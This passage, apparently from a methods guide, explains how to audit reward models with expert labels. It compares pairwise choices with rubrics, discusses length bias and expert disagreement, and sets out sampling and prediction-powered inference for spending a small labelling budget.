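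Errors may account for a larger share of the disagreement in expert audits than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which looked at general requests, including recipes and creative writing. They may also have missed technical mistakes that a specialist would notice. A physician who overlooks a drug interaction has made an error, regardless of which writing style they prefer. Asking separate questions about facts, acceptable risk and tone would therefore give the auditor a separate ceiling on the reward model's score for each, probably with a higher ceiling for facts.

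Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between standard reward models' scores for the preferred answer and the other answer was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of this gap. An auditor can check whether the gap is smaller on pairs that divided the panel, as it should be if the model is to reflect how experts differ.

Voting patterns can sometimes suggest why experts disagree. Each designer in *TASTE* ranked four designs, and Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found no more cycles than random votes would produce, and often fewer. They concluded that the designers shared a weak common ranking rather than splitting into opposing camps. But the test can't rule out two camps. If three designers shared one ranking and the other two shared the opposite one, the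 majority would always follow the three, and there would be no cycles.

An auditor can learn more about a disagreement by going back to the experts. The auditor can show them the same pair of responses several weeks later to see how often they change their minds. Experts who still disagree can then exchange reasons or look at the relevant evidence, as lay raters can. If they accept the same facts and still choose differently, the auditor should record the split instead of forcing a verdict.

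### Agreement and correctness

Disagreement on questions of fact limits how accurate experts can be. When two experts choose different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so experts who agree 70% of the time are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two experts who always agree could both always be wrong.

A reward model's agreement with the expert panel only loosely constrains its accuracy, just as its agreement with the crowd only loosely constrains its agreement with experts. If the panel is correct on 90% of pairs and the model agrees with it on 85%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

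*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that, under one condition, a model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel. When there are two possible answers, the condition is that the model is right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. In the example, that would guarantee at least 85% accuracy. The condition is reasonable if the panel's mistakes are random, but it fails if the same fluent wrong answers mislead both the panel and the reward model.

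Shared mistakes can inflate agreement considerably, as studies of language models show. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models classified the outcomes of 90 research questions, for example as answered or not addressed. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, while human raters agreed at only 0.17. An auditor who saw only the models' agreement would have thought the labels fairly reliable. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models judging how one sentence relates to another were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

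Physicians probably vary more than language models do, but they learn from many of the same textbooks and guidelines and can share an outdated belief. Suppose later trials overturned a rule about a drug, but 60% of a panel's physicians still believe it. On pairs that involve the rule, a reward model would score higher in the audit by preferring the outdated advice than by following the new evidence. The auditor can catch some of these cases by checking a sample of the panel's verdicts, including unanimous ones, against current guidelines and drug labels.

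## Should experts write rubrics or choose between answers?

Experts can either choose the better of two answers, as the physicians did with the warfarin pair, or write a rubric and mark which of its weighted criteria each answer meets. When lawyers tried both methods on the same legal tasks, choosing took less time per judgment, and their choices matched the intended order of the answers much better than their rubric scores did. But much of that advantage may have come from a preference for longer answers, and an auditor can't learn from a choice alone why a reward model went wrong.

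### From a rubric to a test

For the warfarin question, a physician might write a rubric like this one:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen with warfarin | +10 | no | yes |
| Explains the risk of serious bleeding | +7 | no | yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +5 | no | yes |
| Tells the patient to call the clinic | +3 | no | yes |
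| Is friendly and well organized | +2 | yes | no |
| Presents food as making the combination safe | −10 | yes | no |

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, use weights like these to grade AI answers to legal and financial questions. The formula, which they took from HealthBench, is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Answer B earns 25 of 27 points, or 93%. Answer A earns two points for its tone and loses ten for its claim about food, so it scores −30%. The rubric therefore ranks B above A, and a reward model that scores A higher gets the pair wrong, just as it would if the physicians had chosen B directly.

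Both answers' scores are divided by the same number, so only the weights affect their order. Adding up weights can produce an order that experts would reject. In *PRBench*'s scheme, an answer fails if it misses a criterion worth 8 to 10 points, while a criterion worth 1 to 3 is a nice extra. Yet three extras worth 3 points each would outweigh an essential criterion worth 8.

A rubric's main benefit in an audit is that it can show what the reward model ignores. The warfarin pair can't show this by itself, because A and B differ on all six criteria. Across many pairs, the auditor can fit the equation

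r(A) − r(B) ≈ b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where r is the reward model's score, and x for each criterion is 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Each b estimates how many points of reward go with meeting that criterion. If the b for safety warnings is near zero and the b for friendliness is large, the auditor has a likely explanation for the misses. Most criteria apply to a single question, so the auditor has to group them into categories first. *PRBench*'s legal categories include accuracy, procedure and the handling of uncertainty.

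### Fifty-one lawyers try both methods

Researchers at Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey, a legal AI company, built *JudgmentBench* to compare the two methods. Its 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for prospective jurors, come from Harvey's private benchmark. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

Legal work has no answer key, so the researchers created differences in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers under instructions that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". They then checked the differences with GPT-5.4, which picked the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of varying quality produced clearer differences, but the researchers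 wanted hard choices.

The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, an attorney received one answer from each level, then either scored all three with the rubric or made all three pairwise choices, with no ties allowed. The attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. The researchers valued this work at $48,500, counting law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125, although the firms' lawyers worked for free.

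| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons won by the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

How much time choices save depends on the number of answers per question, because experts compare answers in pairs but score them one at a time. At these speeds, comparing two answers takes 1.9 minutes and scoring both takes about 9.5 minutes. With six answers, comparing all 15 pairs takes about as long as scoring every answer, and with more than six, scoring is faster. However, an auditor can reduce comparison time by skipping some pairs, and someone has to write the rubric before scoring can begin.

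### Why the two measures differ so much

The rank correlations make choices look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless, but the gap in win rates is much smaller. Both measures come from the same judgments. The win rate counts each attorney's judgments separately, whereas for the rank correlation, the researchers first pooled the attorneys' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. They had about 17 choices for each pair of levels.

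Pooling attorneys' choices makes a small individual advantage much larger. If each attorney independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher-level answer, a majority of 17 will pick it 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will pick it only 64% of the time. The rank correlation also changes in large steps, because three levels have only six possible orders. Without ties, it is 1 for the right order, 0.5 when two neighboring levels are swapped, and negative for the other three orders.

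In the study, pooled choices put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, close to this prediction, while pooled rubric scores did so for only 57%. As more attorneys apply a rubric, their average scores converge on the order that its criteria and weights produce. If that order differs from the intended one, hiring more attorneys makes the discrepancy more certain, just as collecting more crowd labels reinforces a shared mistake.

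Pooling helps much less when an audit has three experts per pair. By the same arithmetic, a majority of three would recover the intended order 74% of the time from choices and 56% from rubrics. Choices would still be substantially better, but three lawyers' choices would be far less reliable than a correlation of 0.908 might suggest.

### Were the lawyers choosing length?

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a program that always picked the longer answer would have had a much higher win rate than the lawyers. The main experiment therefore can't distinguish a lawyer who recognizes good analysis from one who likes long answers.

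The researchers therefore had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

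win rate before = 50% + Q + L
win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. But the attorneys did not score the new answers with the rubrics, so we don't know how well rubrics would have done on them. The estimate is also rough, as the 95% confidence interval for the share of the advantage not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

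Preferring longer answers may be reasonable, since a longer legal answer may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the new lower-level answers may have improved as they grew. But the attorneys probably didn't read everything closely. At the median speed, three choices take under six minutes, enough to read about 1,400 words at 250 words a minute. In half of the comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, so the three answers together must often have been well over 1,400 words. This should concern auditors, because a reward model that favors long answers will look accurate if the panel also favors them.

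### Why the rubrics did badly

The rubrics may not have measured what the researchers varied. When answers at two levels were compared criterion by criterion, the attorneys' scores tied about three quarters of the time. The total scores were well spread out, so the answers had not all reached the maximum. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness, which left attorneys few criteria for recording better judgment or more careful handling of ambiguity.

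*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives a simple example of two answers that tie under a rubric. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, although an expert comparing them would have a reason to prefer the first.

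Penalties can also put better answers at a disadvantage. When GPT-5.4 graded the legal answers with the same rubrics, its average deduction grew from 1.9 points for intermediate answers to 3.0 for excellent ones. Under the rubric instructions, it had to deduct points for every instance of an error, so longer answers had more chances to lose points. GPT-5.4's average scores ranked excellent answers above good ones on only 23% of tasks, but on 57% once the researchers removed the deductions. Removing them made little difference to the human scores.

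Lawyers may also disagree with the intended order. Attorneys with 20 or more years of experience chose the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. These groups had only seven and three members, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the senior lawyers were careless, or that they saw less value in what the instructions had added.

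A study from another field avoids the problem of constructed quality levels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two at a time. The experts judged five dimensions, including composition and overall quality. Agreement between their rankings averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all experts produced the same ranking. Choices still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. This supports the idea that people compare things more consistently than they score them. But the experts rated each painting on a few broad dimensions instead of checking a list of specific criteria.

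### The case for rubrics

Experts can write criteria that other experts accept. For *PRBench*, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything a grader needed. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. When independent experts checked whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, they agreed 93.9% of the time.

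That figure measures whether individual criteria are valid, which is a weaker test than whether the total score ranks answers correctly. A rubric whose criteria are all valid could still omit an important one or weight them badly. The median legal rubric has 17 criteria, so at that rate an independent expert would dispute roughly one criterion per rubric.

Experts also have to agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade the same AI answers on 101 tasks, and the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The language models o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60. An auditor could therefore have experts write a rubric once, use a model to apply it to new answers, and have experts check a sample. Choices between answers are harder to reuse because each one applies only to the two answers compared.

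Rubrics can also help language models choose as experts do. For *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected experts' choices between answers to research questions. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts 71% of the time when it picked the better answer directly. The researchers then had it grade, from 0 to 4, how fully each answer covered each item in a rubric. They also had it compare the answers directly twice, once in each order, and each time added 4 points to the answer it preferred. The combined score matched the experts' choices 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84% of the time.

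This is a modest gain, and a language model rather than experts wrote the rubrics, partly from published survey articles, though PhD-level annotators thought that 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. The model also graded more generously than the experts, marking items as completely covered 26% of the time, compared with 12% for the experts.

Rubrics can also favor longer answers. When Yifei and colleagues dropped a 250-word limit, one research system's average answer grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage of the rubric items rose from 76% to 85%. A longer answer has more chances to mention those items. If no criterion penalizes padding, the auditor may reward it under either method.

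Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reviews the evidence from law and argues for rubrics as the default. A rubric written for the specific task improves an LLM judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. In GradeLegal, a study of German exams, giving a model a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with the graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered a newer model's agreement. Human graders also benefit from a grading scheme, which narrowed the spread of their marks from 5.25 points to 2.94 in a study by Strecker and colleagues.

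Nagl accepts that choices are better for ordering answers but doubts that *JudgmentBench* is a fair test of rubrics. Its instructions raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. The researchers also tried setting some qualities high and others low, and choices kept their advantage, but GPT-5.4 made those judgments instead of lawyers.

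Nagl's other objection is that students are owed reasons for their grades, which a preference doesn't supply. This matters less in an audit, where only the difference between a reward model's scores counts. The experts' ordering of the answers is enough to test the model, and the auditor needs their reasons only to explain the model's errors.

Rubrics can also give high scores to answers with serious errors. Nagl describes a study by Karp and colleagues in which an LLM judge graded three AI-written rulings for a Polish legal exam. The judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. A medical auditor could face the same problem with an answer that covers every side effect but gets the dose wrong. One remedy is to automatically fail any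 answer that contains certain errors, but experts have to agree on those errors in advance.

### What careful choices look like

Experts can take their time choosing between answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work by models and professionals, often spreadsheets, slides or reports, and explained their preferences in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals.

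The researchers sorted the experts' explanations to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. An auditor can likewise sort a panel's reasons for preferring an answer that the reward model scored lower. Sorting explanations is less systematic than using a rubric, since experts mention only what they noticed, but nobody has to predict which differences will be important.

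Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures give half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so they are not directly comparable with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The grader's agreement with experts was lower for work from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and the researchers still recommend human experts.

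### Using both

One way to combine the methods is to show judges the rubric while they choose. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did this on GDPval tasks, giving language-model judges the rubric, the source files and two unlabeled pieces of work. Three models agreed with each other on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, though they could all make the same mistake, especially if it came from the rubric. Combining the methods does not always help. In a study of US law exams that Nagl cites, using the professor's rubric to compare answers worked no better than using it to score them.

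For an expert audit, it makes more sense to collect the choices first, because someone who has just read a rubric may look only for what is on it and miss an error its author didn't foresee. Once the experts have chosen, they can score both answers against the rubric, and the auditor can look for pairs where the rubric total contradicts the choice. Some of these contradictions will come from careless choices, and others from a missing criterion or a bad weight. Rezaei and colleagues do something similar during training by having a language model compare two answers and turn the differences into new criteria.

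Choices alone can't show whether either answer is good enough. A reward model could rank every pair correctly even if both answers in each pair were dangerous. Zhao and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for paintings by using choices to rank them and setting the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. In a medical audit, physicians could label some answers as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, then use them as reference points for the rest.

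Having experts choose between answers is better for measuring how often a reward model ranks answers as they do, provided the experts have time to read and the auditor includes pairs in which the worse answer is longer. Rubrics are better for finding out which kinds of content the model ignores, and for testing it repeatedly on new answers. Finding ignored content takes many pairs. If three quarters of comparisons tie on a given criterion, as they did with the legal rubrics, only about 100 of 400 pairs can show whether the model ignores it.

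If the reward model grades with a rubric, the auditor shouldn't use the same rubric as the standard. The test would show whether the model applies the criteria correctly, but it would miss any criterion the rubric leaves out. Experts who choose the better answer without ever having seen the rubric could reveal such omissions.

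## How should a small budget of expert labels be spent?

Most audits can afford only a few hundred expert labels. An auditor usually learns the most by collecting one label on each of many different pairs and using a cheap LLM judge to decide which pairs to label. The judge's verdicts can also replace some expert labels, but fewer than one might expect from the judge's accuracy.

### How precise is an audit of 300 pairs?

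Suppose a reward model agrees with the experts on 75% of 300 pairs. Another 300 pairs from the same field would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. When each item is either right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of pairs. Here it is 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes 800 labels, and ±2 points takes 1,800.

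The auditor can also choose the number of labels based on the claim the audit has to support. If the true accuracy is 75%, about 590 labels give an 80% chance that the interval will exclude 70%. With 300 labels, the chance is about 50%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), so it is unreliable on small subsets, such as the pairs about one class of drug. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, advises against it for fewer than a few hundred items. If a reward model gets 28 of 30 pairs right, the formula gives an interval of 84% to 102%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely runs from 79% to 98%.

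### Comparing two reward models

Testing two reward models on the same expert-labeled pairs gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate sets, because a pair that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose model A matches the experts on 75% of pairs and model B on 70%. With separate sets of 300 pairs, the interval for A's five-point lead is ±7.1 points, so B could really be better. With the same 300 pairs for both, the interval shrinks to ±4.3 points if A alone is right on 10% of pairs and B alone on 5%. Separate sets would need about 800 pairs each to match that precision. Miller calls this gain "free", and *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) likewise recommends that the models being compared share as many items as possible.

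The auditor can save even more by first finding the pairs where the two reward models disagree. When both models prefer the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so an expert label on that pair can't change the difference in their accuracy. In this example, the models disagree on only 15% of pairs, and labeling 45 of those would measure A's lead about as precisely as labeling 300 random pairs. These labels would not show how accurate either model is overall, so this method suits an auditor who only has to pick one.

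When an audit compares more reward models, some gaps between them will look convincing by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models on the MMLU benchmark. After correcting for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

### Repeated prompts and repeated experts

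The ±5 points assumes 300 unrelated pairs. An auditor might instead take 60 patients' questions and build five pairs of answers from each. If the reward model misreads a question, it will probably get several of its pairs wrong. When pairs from the same question have a correlation of ρ in whether the model is right, and each question supplies m pairs, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

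With five pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 300 pairs give about as much information as 136 independent ones, and the interval is ±7.3 points. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated errors within each group. For comparing several models at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a mixed-effects model, a regression with a separate adjustment for each group.

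Having the same few experts label many pairs causes a similar problem. Suppose the reward model's agreement rate varies between physicians with a standard deviation of four points. If three physicians label 100 pairs each, the interval for physicians in general widens from ±4.9 to about ±6.7 points, and having those three label more pairs can't remove the extra uncertainty. If 30 physicians label ten pairs each, the interval is only ±5.1 points. The four-point figure is a guess, but the HealthBench data imply that its physicians varied by about 6.5 points in how often they marked a criterion as met.

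Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to compare a simulated model that matched human raters with one that had 30% of its responses randomly altered. In a dataset of social media comments, the same raters had labeled all the comments in each batch of 20. Detecting the difference in accuracy seemed to take only 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches, but took 2,500 when it accounted for them.

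### More pairs or more experts per pair?

For measuring how often a reward model agrees with an individual expert, new pairs are better than second opinions. If each of n pairs has labels from K experts, the variance of the measured accuracy is

(V_pairs + V_experts/K)/n

where V_pairs comes from some pairs being harder than others and V_experts from experts choosing differently on the same pair. More experts per pair shrink only the second part, while more pairs shrink both.

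Suppose two experts disagree on 30% of pairs. V_experts is half the disagreement rate, or 0.15. At 75% accuracy the two parts add up to 0.1875, which leaves 0.0375 for V_pairs. The auditor could spend 300 labels in several ways:

| Pairs | Experts per pair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | ±4.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | ±5.8 points |
| 60 | 5 | ±6.6 points |

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which seems to be the opposite advice. But they scored accuracy against the raters' most common answer, which a few raters can easily get wrong when opinion is divided. On conversations labeled for safety, the smallest budget that detected the difference in accuracy used 40 raters per conversation, while on the social media comments one rater per comment was enough.

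The auditor therefore needs several experts per pair if the standard is the panel's majority, or if the audit must show how experts' opinions are split. Estimating the noise ceiling also takes at least four labels on some pairs. A sensible compromise is to collect one label on most pairs and four on a random subset.

### Sampling where the reward model and a judge disagree

An LLM judge can choose between the answers in thousands of pairs for very little money. Suppose the auditor has a pool of 5,000 pairs, and the judge prefers the same answer as the reward model on 3,750 of them. On these agreed pairs, the experts side with the reward model 92% of the time. On the other 1,250, the disputed pairs, they side with it only 24% of the time. The reward model's overall accuracy is

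0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 24% = 75%

The auditor doesn't know the accuracies of 92% and 24% in advance, but does know how many pairs are in each group. In stratified sampling, the auditor draws a fixed number of pairs at random from each group, or stratum, measures the accuracy in each, and weights the results by the groups' shares of the pool. The estimate is then no longer skewed by drawing too many or too few disputed pairs by chance. With 300 labels, stratifying narrows the interval from ±4.9 to ±3.6 points.

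| Labels on agreed / disputed pairs | Interval, all pairs | Interval, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 225 / 75) | ±4.9 | ±9.7 |
| In proportion to group size (225 / 75) | ±3.6 | ±9.7 |
| Best for overall accuracy (197 / 103) | ±3.5 | ±8.2 |
| Equal split (150 / 150) | ±3.7 | ±6.8 |

The third row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. This barely improves the overall estimate. Extra labels on disputed pairs are more useful for finding the reward model's mistakes. The equal split loses almost no overall precision and should find about 126 misses for the auditor to read, compared with 75 under proportional sampling.

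Without the weights, the equal split would understate accuracy at 58%, because the auditor deliberately oversampled pairs that the reward model was likely to get wrong. Each label on an agreed pair represents 25 pairs in the pool, while each label on a disputed pair represents about eight. Active sampling applies the same idea to individual pairs. Each pair has its own probability of selection, often based on the judge's uncertainty, and the auditor weights its label by one divided by that probability.

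The auditor should always have experts label some of the pairs on which the reward model and the judge agree. Both may favor fluent wrong answers, and only experts can reveal those mistakes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Scoring reward models against the judge alone, even on all 5,000 pairs, can rank them in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how. Suppose several reward models each get right every pair the judge gets right, plus some of those it gets wrong. The best model disagrees with the judge most often, so it gets the lowest score, and the resulting ranking is the exact reverse of the true one.

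Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the judge's large sample and uses experts to correct its errors. For each pair, let e be 1 if the reward model prefers the expert's answer and 0 if not, and let j be the same with the judge's answer in place of the expert's. The estimate is

(average of j over N unlabeled pairs) + (average of e − j over n expert-labeled pairs)

Suppose the judge agrees with the reward model on 76% of the unlabeled pairs. Experts label another 200. On 14 of these, the judge agreed with the reward model but the expert did not, and on 10 the expert agreed with it but the judge did not. The average correction is (10 − 14)/200, or −2 percentage points, so the reward model's estimated accuracy is 74%.

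If the expert-labeled pairs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the average of j cancels out in expectation. A poor judge just makes it less precise. The variance is

Var(j)/N + Var(e − j)/n

With 5,000 unlabeled pairs the first part is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge is wrong about whether the reward model matches the expert. Suppose it is right 88% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two directions, and that the reward model's true accuracy is 75%. Then Var(e − j) is 0.12, compared with 0.1875 for e alone, and the total variance is

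0.1875/5,000 + 0.12/200 = 0.00064

Experts alone would need about 290 labels to do as well, so the judge has added the equivalent of 90.

This version trusts the judge's verdicts fully. A tuned version averages the PPI estimate with the plain expert average, giving PPI a weight λ that minimizes the variance:

λ = Cov(e, j)/((1 + n/N) Var(j))

In this example, λ is 0.65 and the 200 labels are worth about 360. The interval shrinks from ±6.0 points with experts alone to ±4.5. Tuning matters more when the judge is weaker:

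| Method, with 200 expert labels | Worth, if judge is right 88% of the time | Worth, if judge is right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 200 labels | 200 labels |
| PPI, judge trusted fully | 290 | 165 |
| PPI, tuned weight | 360 | 240 |

Trusting the weaker judge fully is worse than ignoring it. In practice, the auditor has to estimate λ from the same 200 labels, so the real gain will be slightly smaller than the table shows.

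### When can a judge save more than half the labels?

However many pairs the judge labels, it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between e and j. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with a random sample of expert labels and the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts. They then proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, which means saving half of them.

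In a reward model audit with two answers and no ties, the judge correctly assesses the reward model's choice exactly when the judge and the expert pick the same answer. The theorem therefore compares the judge's pairwise accuracy with the reward model's.

When a judge is exactly as accurate as the reward model, half of its objections are false alarms, raised on pairs the reward model got right. For example, if each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pairs and the judge catches 60 of the reward model's mistakes, it misses the other 40. Those 40 are also errors by the judge, so its remaining 60 errors must be false alarms. Catches and false alarms are equal however many mistakes the judge catches. If the judge is less accurate than the reward model, more than half of its objections are false. An objection from either kind of judge is therefore no better than a coin toss at identifying a reward model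 error, and only an expert can settle it.

The doubling is a best case that requires a nearly perfect reward model. By the same reasoning, if the reward model and the judge are both 75% accurate, the judge can make 200 labels worth at most 300. If the judge's errors split evenly between overlooked mistakes and false alarms, the 200 labels are worth about 225.

A highly accurate judge doesn't necessarily save expert labels either. Suppose a reward model is right on 94% of pairs, and a judge approves a random 94% of its choices. The judge would be right about 89% of the time but wouldn't save any expert labels.

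If the judge is stronger than the reward model and makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could in principle quadruple the value of the labels. The judge in the worked example makes about half as many errors as the reward model but multiplies the labels' value by only 1.8, because reaching the limit requires the most helpful possible pattern of errors. When Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

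Auditors of reward models may do better than this, since many reward models are small and the best available judges are far more capable. Judging can also be easier than the reward model's task, for instance if the judge can look up drug interactions and the reward model can't. But expert disagreement also limits how accurate the judge can be. No judge can match individual experts on 88% of pairs unless two experts agree at least 79% of the time. In fields where experts often disagree, the 78% column is more realistic.

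The theorem also applies to human labelers. An auditor could use crowd labels in place of the judge's verdicts, and PPI would correct their bias. But if the reward model is more accurate than the crowd's majority vote, crowd labels can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

### How many pairs should go to the experts?

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a rule for dividing money between judge and experts. Their method learns from a small set of trusted labels how to convert the judge's scores into expected expert scores, then applies the conversion to everything else. If the judge scores n items and experts label m of them, the variance is roughly

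σ²_eval/n + σ²_cal/m

where σ²_eval measures how much the items vary and σ²_cal how uncertain each expert label leaves the conversion. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

m/n = √(judge's cost per item / expert's cost per item) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval)

The share of items that experts should label is inversely proportional to the square root of their cost, so experts who cost four times as much should label half as large a share.

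Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 standing in for the experts at 16 times the judge's cost. In one setup with 1,000 prompts and 50 trusted labels, 90% of the variance came from the conversion. The rule gives an optimal share of about 17% of prompts to label, so labeling 5% was too little for the best precision, though it was cheap and still ranked the models well. Any budget can be checked by comparing the experts' share of the spending with the conversion's share of the variance, which are equal at the optimum.

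The cost gap is far wider with human experts. At seven minutes per judgment and $150 an hour, a physician's label costs $17.50. If the judge costs one cent per pair, applying the rule to the PPI example gives about 10,000 judge verdicts for 200 expert labels. Using 10,000 verdicts instead of 5,000 would lower the variance by only about 3%, so once the judge has covered a few thousand pairs, nearly all the remaining money should go to experts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule from the cost ratio and the judge's error.

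A judge's apparent precision was also misleading in the experiments. When Landesberg and Narayan computed intervals from raw judge scores, the intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. With 5% of items labeled, intervals computed as if the learned conversion were exact contained the true value only 22% of the time. Refitting the conversion on resampled data and correcting its remaining bias raised that rate to 95%.

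A conversion learned on one policy's answers may also fail on another's. One worked for three similar policies but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each new policy with 50 to 200 trusted labels. Reward model auditors should do the same before reusing a conversion on a new policy's answers.

### Better sampling or better estimation?

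Stratified sampling and PPI both use the judge's verdicts, so combining them doesn't add their gains together. In the worked example, proportional stratified sampling makes 200 labels as informative as about 360, exactly as tuned PPI does. Applying PPI within the strata would add nothing, because the judge gives the same verdict on every pair in a stratum.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on real data. They took three sets of human preferences, along with human verdicts on 19 question-answering systems, hid the labels, and simulated buying a quarter of them under different procedures. In the basic procedure, they sorted items into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference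 data and more than twice as high for most of the question-answering systems.

After this step, even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the labels, lowered the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. On the preference data without score groups, the same kind of correction had lowered it by 5% to 38%.

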